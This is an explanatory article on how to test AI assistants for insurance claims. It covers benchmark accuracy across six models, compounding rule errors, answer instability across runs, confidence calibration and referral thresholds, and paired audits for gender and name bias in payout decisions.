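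The experts and the answer key disagree on about 3% of payout decisions, which is a good result for an answer key but limits what it can measure. Without further review, nobody knows which is wrong in those cases, so a tester who wants to show that an assistant's error rate is below 1% would have to settle the disagreements first.

### How six models did

*InsClaimBench* tests GPT-5.6-Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini-3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. By December 2026, every developer except DeepSeek had released a newer generation. The newer models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had ranked among its top three in November, as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

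| Model | Single rules right | All rules in a claim right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
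| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |

Payout-decision accuracy ranges from 74.23% to 80.19%, so even the best model gets about one claim in five wrong. The top three models are within a percentage point of each other, too close to rank on 375 families of related cases. To score in the last column, a model must make the right decision and give an amount within one yuan or 0.01% of the reference, whichever is larger. Those scores vary much more, from 47.54% to 73.15%.

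When a model correctly refuses a claim, the amount is automatically correct, because it is zero. The gap between the last two columns therefore consists entirely of claims that the model correctly approved but calculated the wrong payment for. These are about 6% of all claims for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 27% for Qwen3.5-27B. The two models are five points apart on the payout decision, so an insurer that looked only at that decision would miss that Qwen3.5-27B pays the wrong amount more than four times as often.

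Medical claims were the hardest type for every model, with payout-decision accuracy between 65.05% and 73.51%. Kimi-K2.6 scored 86.80% on motor claims and 69.91% on medical ones, so a health insurer choosing a model by its overall score would be relying partly on its accuracy on motor claims. None of these scores separates wrongful denials from wrongful payments.

Some of the 17-point gap between the models (80%) and the experts (96.79%) probably comes from the different materials they were given, though nobody has measured how much. The experts had the atomic rules and the calculation rules, and had judged the rules one by one before deciding whether to pay. The models decided about payment in a separate request that contained the complete claim file but neither the rule texts nor their own earlier answers.

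The same difference may explain why event and causation was the worst module for all six models, at 70.21% to 75.58%, but the best for the experts, at 97.61%. In the worked example, this module includes the waiting period and its exceptions. A model given only the file and a request to judge causation might easily treat these as a question of coverage. For GPT-5.6-Sol, errors in this module came with a wrong payout decision 42% of the time, against 63% for eligibility and 59% for coverage, which fits the idea that some of these errors are disagreements about which module a question belongs to. Work to reduce wrong decisions should still start with this module, because GPT-5.6-Sol got it wrong in 1,006 cases and about 425 of those ended in a wrong decision, compared with about 176 for eligibility and 186 for coverage.

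### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of single rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Most of this is arithmetic. If each of 23 judgments has a 95.48% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%, close to what the benchmark observed. To get every rule right in 99% of claims, a model would need to be right on about 99.96% of single rules. A vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" can therefore describe a system that makes at least one mistake in most files.

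Assuming that errors are independent works poorly for some of the other models. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would get every rule right in about 4% of claims, but it did so in 26.51%. Its errors must be concentrated in certain claims, which leaves more of the others without errors. One property rule accounts for a good part of this concentration, because the model misjudged it in 77% of property cases.

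When errors bunch together, more files come through without a mistake, but the same claimants are affected each time. GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged a rule about whether an expense falls under an exclusion in 44% of property cases, despite its high average accuracy. An insurer using that model could wrongly assess nearly half of the claims that depend on this rule while still reporting excellent overall accuracy. Testers should publish error rates for each rule or clause and examine the worst ones most closely.

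The experts' published figures don't fit this arithmetic. They got 93.99% of individual rules right, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, yet got every rule right in 92.46% of cases. For both figures to hold, their errors would have to fall in about 7.5% of cases, with roughly four-fifths of the rules wrong in each. That seems unlikely for experienced adjusters, so the second figure may have been calculated differently, and comparing it with the models' 36.90% would be unreliable.

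### Right payment, wrong reason

GPT-5.6-Sol makes the right payout decision in 80% of claims but gets all the rules right in only 37%, because a mistake about one rule doesn't always change the decision. If a claim fails on two grounds, the model can still correctly refuse it after finding only one. A mistake about an exclusion also makes no difference if an exception cancels that exclusion anyway.

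GPT-5.6-Sol made the right payout decision but got at least one rule wrong in 48.20% of all claims, or 60% of the claims it decided correctly. Kimi-K2.6, the most accurate model on payout decisions, got at least one rule wrong in 84% of the claims it decided correctly, and it got both the decision and every rule right in under 13% of all claims. Much less often, in 2% to 5% of claims depending on the model, a model got every rule right but the decision wrong.

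An assistant can harm a claimant by giving the wrong reason for a correct refusal. Suppose a patient claims for treatment during a waiting period and no exception applies, so the insurer owes nothing. The assistant recommends refusal, but on the ground that she concealed an earlier illness. The insurer sends her a letter accusing her of dishonesty, and the accusation may stay on her record when she next applies for cover. She spends weeks collecting doctors' letters to show that she disclosed the illness. If she succeeds, a reviewer may notice the waiting period and refuse her again for a reason that is new to her, or may check only the disputed point and pay a claim that the policy doesn't support. With an accurate letter, she would have known from the start that an appeal was pointless unless she could find an exception, such as one for accidents.

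A test that compares only decisions and amounts would pass this case. The reference answer should therefore include the clause or fact that settles the claim, and the tester should compare it with the reason in the letter. *InsClaimBench* comes close to this, but it had models judge rules and payouts in separate requests. A wrong rule judgment shows that the model misunderstands something about the claim, but the model might have given a different reason in a letter.

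### Changing one fact

A paired test runs the same case twice with one fact changed and compares the results. Changing a relevant fact should often reverse the decision. If Laura's policy pays only if a power cut lasts more than 12 hours, the assistant should pay when the cut lasts 20 hours and refuse when it lasts eight. Changing the make of her refrigerator should have no effect. Testers also change claimants' names to look for unequal treatment, and the decision should normally stay the same.

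Comparing each variant with its original gives 3,405 pairs in *InsClaimBench*. The simplest measures are sensitivity, the share of required changes that the model makes, and invariance, the share of answers that stay the same when they should. A tester needs both, because a model can score high on invariance by rarely changing its answers. On module judgments, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest invariance of the six models, at 93.83%, and the lowest sensitivity, at 51.83%, so it kept the same answer in nearly half of the cases where the answer should have changed.

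Neither measure requires the answers to be correct, since a model can change its answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Three stricter measures deal with this:

| Measure | Pairs it counts | What counts as a failure | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module update failure | The model judged a module correctly in the original, and the right answer changes | The model judges the module wrongly in the variant | 28.57% to 39.98% |
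| Payment adjustment failure | The model judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and had the original amount right | The amount in the variant is wrong | 8.69% to 18.89% |
| Masked module error | The right amount stays the same, the model has it right both times, and at least one module should change | The model gets a changed module wrong in either version | 27.41% to 68.03% |

Module judgments are either true or false, so a module update failure means that the model gave the same answer to the original claim and to the version with the new fact. This happened in 29% to 40% of the cases where the model had judged the original claim correctly. Single rules were easier than modules, as GPT-5.6-Sol judged both versions correctly for 84% of the rules that should change and for 68% of the modules.

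The second measure is how often a model identifies the new fact correctly but still gives the wrong amount. Gemini-3.8-Flash got the changed rules and the original amount right in 2,027 pairs, but gave the wrong amount for the variant in 9% of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly better, but only 1,415 of its pairs qualified, and those were probably the easier ones. The third measure is how often a model gets the payment right but the judgment wrong. It covers only 111 to 147 pairs per model, so the differences between models are imprecise.

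Claimants face this problem whenever they add something to a file. If an insurer refuses a driver's claim because there is no police report, and the driver then sends one, the assistant should reconsider. The benchmark is an easier test because the model saw each version separately, with no earlier refusal. An assistant that rereads a file containing its own refusal might be less likely to reverse its decision. A tester can check this by giving the assistant the original claim, letting it decide, and then adding the missing document.

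### What carries over to a real claims department

*InsClaimBench* acknowledges that its synthetic files are much less messy than real ones, which may have two dates for the same accident, an unreadable invoice and a page missing from the policy. Real files would probably lower the scores. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the files and was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-pro generate a second set of cases and compared each model's payout-decision accuracy on the two sets. Across 24 comparisons, the largest difference was 1.09 percentage points and every confidence interval included zero, so GPT-5.6-Sol doesn't seem to have benefited from being tested on files it wrote.

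Other features of the test probably make the models look worse than a finished assistant would. The models had no tools, although ordinary software can apply a benefit formula without arithmetic mistakes once it has the right inputs. They also had no search program to fetch the relevant clauses. Such a program could have helped them, but it could also have introduced errors. No reviewer checked their recommendations.

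An insurer could instead have the model judge the rules and let fixed software combine its judgments into a decision, but the separate requests make the effect of this design hard to predict. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it would correct the 5% of claims in which the model had every rule right and still decided wrongly. It might also get wrong some of the 48% in which the model decided correctly despite a rule error. The insurer would have to test both designs on its own policies. It would also need its own rules, because the benchmark's full list of rules and formulas is proprietary and outsiders can check the logic only in the worked example.

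### Studies with other kinds of answers

InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACL computational linguistics conference, covers less of the same process. According to *InsClaimBench*, it has models reason from the facts of a case and the policy clauses to a verdict on the claim. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a model reasons correctly from the policy wording, but it leaves out the payout amount, where the six models differed most.

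Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, used the repairs recorded in an archive of about two million car warranty claims as the correct answers. They trained a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to predict the repair from the customer's complaint and the technician's diagnosis. Human graders compared its predictions with the recorded repairs in 200 cases and accepted 81.5%, counting answers with minor omissions as correct. Versions without this training scored 56.0% to 64.4%, excluding answers too unclear to grade.

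When Mo and colleagues limited the comparison to records with clear and consistent text, the trained model's score rose to 92.0%, so part of its apparent error rate came from faults in the archived records. The higher figure better reflects what the model learned, but it is a less reliable guide to live performance because an insurer can't set aside claims that technicians describe badly. The result also depended on how strictly the graders scored. Using the same pass mark, a second language model failed only 81 of 1,500 predictions (5.4%), while people had failed 18.5% of the 200 they graded. The researchers read those 81 and found that 19 were correct answers in different words and 23 named the wrong part altogether.

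Tyres with damaged sidewalls show both the benefit and the risk of training a model on archived claims. US safety guidance is to replace such a tyre, and of 2,953 claims that mentioned this kind of damage, technicians had recorded a repair in only four. The trained model predicted one repair. The same model with only a prompt predicted 262, apparently because it relied on the general fact that mechanics can patch punctures. Training corrected the model's predictions here, but if technicians had been patching sidewalls for years against the guidance, a model that learned to do the same would have scored just as well. Repair records are also safer to learn from than denial records, because a technician is describing work on a car, while an insurer is deciding whether to pay out its own money.

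Mostert and Altahhan (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Models to Assess Insurance Claims*, used only seven claims, adapted from real ones at a bicycle insurer, and judged the email the claimant would receive. The model first lists reasons the claim may be invalid, then argues the other side, reaches a verdict and writes to the claimant. A second prompt produces an annoyed customer's objections to the email, a third produces an ombudsman's decision on which objections are fair, and the model then rewrites the email.

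An email passed if it didn't approve an invalid claim, asked for all the evidence the policy required, made no impossible or needlessly heavy demands, and didn't contradict itself. GPT-4o was the strongest of the four 2024 models. Four of its seven first emails passed, as did six of its seven second emails. The extra round fixed three emails but caused one that had passed to fail. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is wide, from 42% to nearly 100%.

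This study is valuable because it uncovered kinds of failure that a comparison of payout amounts would miss. One email asked for photographs or witnesses to prove that the claimant had locked the bicycle properly, which hardly any cyclist could supply. Other emails asked claimants to confirm that they would pay the excess, although the insurer simply deducts it. In one run, the simulated customer insisted that the bicycle had been unattended for less than the 18 hours the policy allowed, although the claim said it had been left for days. In another, the simulated ombudsman waived the policy's requirement to provide the remains of the broken lock, which made a wrongful payment more likely.

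Mostert and Altahhan fail an email that approves an invalid claim, but none of their pass criteria directly fails an email that refuses a valid one. An insurer using their method would have to add that criterion and include many more valid claims to test whether the assistant wrongly refuses them.

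## Testing whether decisions are stable and doubtful claims reach a person

An assistant usually processes a claimant's file once, so the claimant never finds out if a second run would have produced a different decision. A tester who runs each reference case only once doesn't find out either. Testers therefore rerun cases, both unchanged and with changes that should not affect the decision. They also check whether the assistant refers claims to a person when it is likely to get them wrong.

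### Running the same claim again

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely option, but identical requests can still get different answers. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, which slightly changes the calculation. The same claim could therefore, in principle, get a different decision depending on how busy the server is.

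In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US appeal cases on which the judges had split, and asked three 2024 models which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them, because the model had weighed the arguments differently. A reviewer who reads one well-argued refusal therefore cannot tell that the next run might have argued for payment.

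Those cases were hard by design. Instability varies a lot with the task and the model, so an insurer has to measure it in the model it uses. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), only 14.2% of patients got highly consistent assessments over ten runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules to check contracts against company policies, and it gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97.0% of its decisions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold difference in instability between models grading the same material, two of them from the same developer.

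The usual measure is the flip rate, but the term is used for two different numbers. One is the share of cases whose answer changes at all across repeated runs. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of medical triage, reports that this happened in 13 of 50 cases across ten runs of a method that used web search. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Order* that this number can only rise as the tester adds runs. They also report the other number, pairwise disagreement, which is the share of pairs of runs that give different answers. A tester can compare it across studies with different numbers of runs. If 20 runs of a claim produce 14 payments and 6 refusals, 14 × 6 = 84 of the 190 possible pairs disagree, or 44%.

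Average accuracy can hide all of this. Suppose two assistants each decide the same 1,000 valid claims repeatedly. The first refuses the same 50 every time. The second always pays 800 of them but has a 25% chance of refusing each of the other 200, so it also refuses about 50 per run. Its accuracy stays between roughly 94% and 96% across runs, but the people it refuses keep changing, and two neighbours with the same policy and the same spoiled food could get different decisions by chance. Its pairwise flip rate is 7.5%, and over ten runs about 189 claimants would be paid at least once and refused at least once.

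Taking the majority of five runs would cut the second assistant's refusals from about 50 to about 21. It would not help the first assistant, and it would make a wrong decision more likely on any claim the model gets wrong more often than right. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked seven models nine coverage questions about a simplified hospital insurance policy, ten times each. Five models got the same score every time, always missing the same two questions. In one, a police officer's son had bitten him while he was off duty. The five models wrongly applied an exclusion for injuries arising from police service every time, so every claimant in that position would lose.

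Comparing only the decisions may also miss differences between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues had small open models place medical orders in a simulated record system, running each task five times. With the larger model at its more random setting, the orders varied across runs in all 43 tasks that produced any, but in 22 of those tasks the benchmark recorded a failure every time. A decision is not stable if the assistant refuses a claim five times on three different grounds, so a claims test should also compare the amount and the stated reason.

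### Changes that should not affect the answer

In a paired test where the decision should stay the same, the tester might rewrite the claimant's account in short, angry sentences or put the invoice before the photographs. An expert confirms that nothing relevant has changed, and the tester runs both versions several times. Some decisions would have differed between runs even without the change, so *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) first measures how often identical reruns disagree and counts only the disagreement above that rate. If identical reruns disagree 4% of the time and the original and reworded versions disagree 9% of the time, the rewording accounts for about 5 percentage points.

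*InsClaimBench* gives an idea of how large the problem is in insurance, but it doesn't subtract such a baseline. By its invariance measure, GPT-5.6-Sol changed 3.6% of single-rule judgments and 10.3% of module judgments that should have stayed the same.

Wording affects models more than it affects physicians. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions and compared five models' triage advice with physicians' advice. More emotional or colloquial wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points. A rewrite can accidentally change the medical picture, so they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Across all kinds of rewriting, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8. The models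 are now old, but using physicians' advice to check the rewrites is worth copying.

Document order matters most when documents conflict, as when the claimant's repairer and the insurer's assessor disagree about what caused a leak. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models a health question with one correct and one incorrect document. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that reordering the same medical evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes. Some of those models had settled on a diagnosis before seeing all the evidence, which is a good reason to put the decisive document last in some test files.

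### Dynamic testing of medical models

A fixed set of rewrites tests only for weaknesses that someone thought of beforehand. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used software agents that chose each alteration based on the model's earlier answers.

One of their tests has 415 multiple-choice questions, each with a clinical note and the patient's own account. The model answers the original question five times at temperature zero, and the majority answer becomes the reference. An agent then alters the question in the way it predicts is most likely to change the answer, without changing the medical facts. It might make the patient sound angry, or add a sentence to the note about a recent similar case or a senior doctor's opinion. The model answers five more times, and the test records whether the majority answer has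 changed. Across 15 models, adding a sentence to the note changed the majority answer in 81.1% of cases on average, compared with 24.1% for changes of emotional tone and 23.9% for changes of language or style.

A claims file often contains sentences of the first kind, such as a handler's remark that a similar claim last month turned out to be fraudulent. But, as with invariance, the test doesn't check whether either answer was right. The questions also deliberately omit detail, so many are probably close calls. Majorities can also shift by chance. If a model chooses one of two answers 90% of the time, the majorities from two sets of five answers will differ in about 2% of comparisons, but if it chooses that answer 60% of the time, they will differ in 43%. An insurer using this method should put some unaltered cases through the second round to see how often the majority shifts by chance.

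Another of their tests starts with 100 exam questions the model has already answered correctly. An agent alters each question over up to five rounds, with six kinds of alteration available, and stops at the first wrong answer. Some alterations change the right answer. For example, the agent may invert the question, or insert a body temperature of 48°C and add an option saying that the text contains impossible information. About 94% of the questions eventually drew a wrong answer. Physicians had checked samples of the alterations most likely to produce flawed questions and judged 86% to 97% of them valid, so flawed questions explain only a small part of these failures.

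A model that failed each altered question 43% of the time, independently, would fail at least once in five rounds 94% of the time. The 94% is therefore not the share of ordinary questions on which these models are unreliable. The search is good at finding weaknesses, but the tester still needs a random sample of ordinary claims to learn how often those weaknesses affect claimants.

### Incomplete files, poor scans and invented facts

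To test for missing evidence, a tester removes a document that the policy requires from a complete reference case. The assistant should then ask for the document or refer the claim to a person. Removing a document that the policy doesn't require shouldn't change the decision. An assistant may still give an answer when it has been told it can say that it can't tell. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) included 162 exam questions whose correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of them.

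A fixed rule can be more dependable here. In a very small set of fictional medical cases, *Grading the Graders* (2026) found that a model gave confident diagnoses without any laboratory results. A rule that checked whether the necessary fields were filled caught all three failures, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms. An insurer could run a similar check before the assistant sees the claim.

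*InsClaimBench* uses only text, so its scores don't cover scanned documents, which Allianz's Insurance Copilot still struggles with. A tester can make a legible invoice harder to read by photographing it in bad light, cropping it or lowering the resolution, and still know the right amount from the original. The results should separate amounts the assistant read correctly, amounts it reported as unreadable, and the harmful cases, where it passed on a wrong amount without a warning. The test set should also include documents written to mislead the assistant, since claimants and others may submit them.

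Summaries need a separate test because a reviewer may never open the file behind them. The tester splits each summary into single statements and looks for the passage that supports each one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines how well models support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Software can check that a quotation appears in the file, but a person or a second model has to judge whether it supports the statement. The tester can also ask about something missing from the file, such as the date of a police report when the file has no police report. On such questions, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time under the best conditions, and the median model about 25% of the time.

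### Deciding which claims to refer

An insurer can let the assistant decide a claim only when its confidence is above a threshold, and refer the rest to a person. The confidence may be a percentage that the model states when asked, or a probability calculated from its output. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities that matter at each threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases that the assistant decides, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, of which the assistant would get 110 wrong:

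| Confidence needed to decide | Claims decided (coverage) | Wrong decisions | Error rate among decided claims | Errors among referred claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 (40%) | 8 | 2.0% | 102 |
| 85% | 700 (70%) | 32 | 4.6% | 78 |
| 70% | 900 (90%) | 72 | 8.0% | 38 |
| No threshold | 1,000 (100%) | 110 | 11.0% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 85% means staff review 300 fewer claims, but it adds 24 wrong decisions. The insurer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and confirm the error rate on another, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by luck. Even then, 8 errors in 400 claims are consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 4%.

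An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Testers usually group the answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If 600 answers at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, and 400 at 70% confidence are right 68% of the time, the gaps are 10 and 2 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points.

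Even a perfectly calibrated assistant may not help an insurer choose which claims to refer to a person. One that reports 89% confidence on every claim, and gets 89% of them right, gives doubtful claims the same score as the rest. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that what matters is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a Microsoft model had a calibration error of 33 points, but a randomly chosen right answer had an 81% chance of getting higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer could use such a model by setting the referral threshold from test results instead of taking the percentages literally.

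### How well confidence predicts errors

Most of the recent evidence comes from medical exam questions, which are more clear-cut than insurance claims. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked GPT-6 Sol for the probability that each of its 1,373 answers was correct. It put 93.2% of them at 90% or higher, but only 85.9% of that group were correct. The group included 180 of its 237 errors, so an insurer that sent only answers below 90% to a person would have referred few questions and missed most of the errors. The study also tested Jev, a "decision model" that chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev put only 52.9% of its answers at 90% or higher, and 93.4% of those were correct. GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate as Jev when it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, so its probabilities ranked its answers well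 enough, but 90% was the wrong threshold for it.

Thresholds don't transfer between decision models either. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models and found that the error rate among answers with a probability of at least 90% ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%. Setting a threshold is even harder for language models that rate nearly everything at the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models in *InsClaimBench*, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

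Chance also affects which claims are referred to a person. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that decision models usually repeat their decisions but that their probabilities shift slightly between runs, so a claim near the threshold may go to a person one day and not the next. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every Jev verdict that changed across five runs had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Referring cases in that range would remove most of this instability but give staff more work.

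A model's confidence is least useful when the file is wrong. When Han and colleagues gave their models only the incorrect document, average accuracy fell to 42.5%, and in comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher confidence slightly more often. Having the models answer only the questions they were most confident about lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a second program to recognise confident errors and combined its score with the model's confidence. When the models answered only about a quarter of the questions, this raised accuracy by 33 percentage points over using confidence alone. The program learned from questions of the same kind with known answers, and an insurer would have to collect such examples from its own claims. Until it has them, it can refer every claim with a missing document or two conflicting reports to a person, however confident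 the assistant is.

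## Testing for unequal treatment by changing the claimant's identity

An assistant can decide most claims correctly and still treat some claimants worse than others. A tester can check for this with a paired test that changes only the claimant's identity. Laura's policy covers her spoiled food on the same terms whatever her name or gender.

### From job applications to language models

Economists first used the method on employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with distinctively White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than those with distinctively Black-sounding names. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, call such experiments the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. Real applicants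 differ in schooling and experience as well as name, but in these experiments the researcher assigns names to the résumés.

This method is easy to use on language models. A tester can send a model the same résumé under two names in separate requests, and the model can't compare them, whereas an employer who received both would notice. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, asked ChatGPT to rate fictitious job applicants whose profiles differed only in their names. In the same year, Tamkin and colleagues varied people's demographic details across 70 kinds of decision, to give developers a way to look for discrimination before deployment. The results of these early studies conflicted. As Vohra and Ravikiran recount in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Lippens found penalties for minority applicants, while Tamkin and colleagues found favouritism towards women and minorities.

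### Counting the claims that switch

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 claims under identities A and B. The assistant approves 870 claims under both identities and refuses 88 under both. It approves 30 only for A and 12 only for B. The net gap is

(30 − 12) / 1,000 = 1.8 percentage points

The 958 claims with the same decision both times say nothing about which identity does better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 42 that switched. If identity made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour A or B, and the test measures how far the split is from even:

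(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. If the same approval rates, 90.0% and 88.2%, had come from two separate sets of 1,000 claims instead of from paired claims, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

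Some of the 42 claims would also have switched in identical reruns, but this doesn't undermine the result because random switches should favour A and B about equally. If 21 claims had favoured each identity, the net gap would have been zero, and the tester would have needed the baseline from identical reruns to tell whether identity was affecting individual decisions.

The gap also doesn't show which group the assistant treats correctly. The extra approvals for A could be wrongful payments, or the missing approvals for B could be wrongful denials. A tester can calculate both error rates for each identity by running the paired test on reference cases.

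A test of 1,000 claims has about an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point gap if 4.2% of decisions switch. Detecting a one-point gap would require about 3,300 claims.

### Gender in 1,388 vehicle claims

Researchers call a study of this kind an audit. In *AI-Based Claims Handling*, Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand (2025) tested language models for accuracy and bias on simulated claims in four areas of insurance. Their main results are about accuracy, which reached 94% on complex claims involving several parties and policies. In a later audit, *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues note that this earlier work compared only men with women and gave the models the information in only one form.

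In their own audit, published in 2026, Huang and colleagues used 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the damage, the vehicle's value, the policy's expiry date, and the minimum and maximum cover. They varied the claimant's stated gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the claim included the claimant's name, and whether it included a short written account of the accident. This 4 × 2 × 2 design produced 16 versions of each claim, and running them all on six models took 133,248 evaluations. Each time, the model judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

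The researchers used McNemar's test for eligibility, a paired t-test for amounts, and a similar test based on ranks for severity. The paired t-test divides the average difference between two versions of the same claim by the standard error of that average.

Four gender values make six pairs, and the researchers compared each pair under all four combinations of name and account, giving 24 comparisons per model for each outcome. With 24 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, a model that treated all claimants equally would have a 71% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest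 to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k* × 0.05 / 24. It counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

When the models had both the name and the account, none of the six showed a significant gap between men and women. Three models showed a significant gap of some kind:

| Model | Information beyond gender and vehicle details | Who did better | Gap | p-value |
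|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not specified over female | $157 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not specified over non-binary | $142 | 0.0051 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over female | $288 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over non-binary | $242 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over male | $147 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Male over female | $128 | 0.0094 |
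| GPT-4o | Account only | Non-binary over male | $236 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5 | Name only | Not specified over male | $136 | 0.0006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Account only | Non-binary over not specified | 1.7 points in eligibility | 0.0015 |

Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant gaps. No model showed significant gaps when it had neither the name nor the account. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since released newer models, so the audit's design is now more useful to an insurer than its ranking of models.

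The evidence is stronger for some of the nine gaps than for others. Huang and colleagues write that their main conclusions also hold under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05 / 24, or about 0.0021. But by their published p-values, three of the nine gaps fail that test, including the only gap between men and women and the one in which GPT-4o favoured non-binary claimants after the name was removed. The researchers also corrected each model and outcome separately, which makes 18 sets of comparisons. If no real gaps existed, about one of the 18 sets would still contain a false finding on average, so the single results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro need repeating before anyone relies on them.

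### One name for each gender

The audit used the name James for men, Mary for women, Alex for non-binary claimants and Taylor for claimants with no gender specified. GPT-4o's gaps in favour of "not specified" all appeared when the file included the name Taylor, and none was significant without it, so the model may have been responding to the name rather than the missing gender. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed gaps without names, so the gender field can have an effect by itself. Those were different gaps, though, and GPT-4o's was one of the three that fail the stricter correction. The researchers also did not test directly whether including the name changed the size of any gap. This matters because a gap can be significant in one setting and not in another even if its true size is the same in both.

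The result of an audit can depend on which names the testers choose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex. One small open model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate everyone's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but nearly all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names. On a scale of 0 to 10, the other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. A tester who had used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against White men. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, but it is a good reason to use several names per group.

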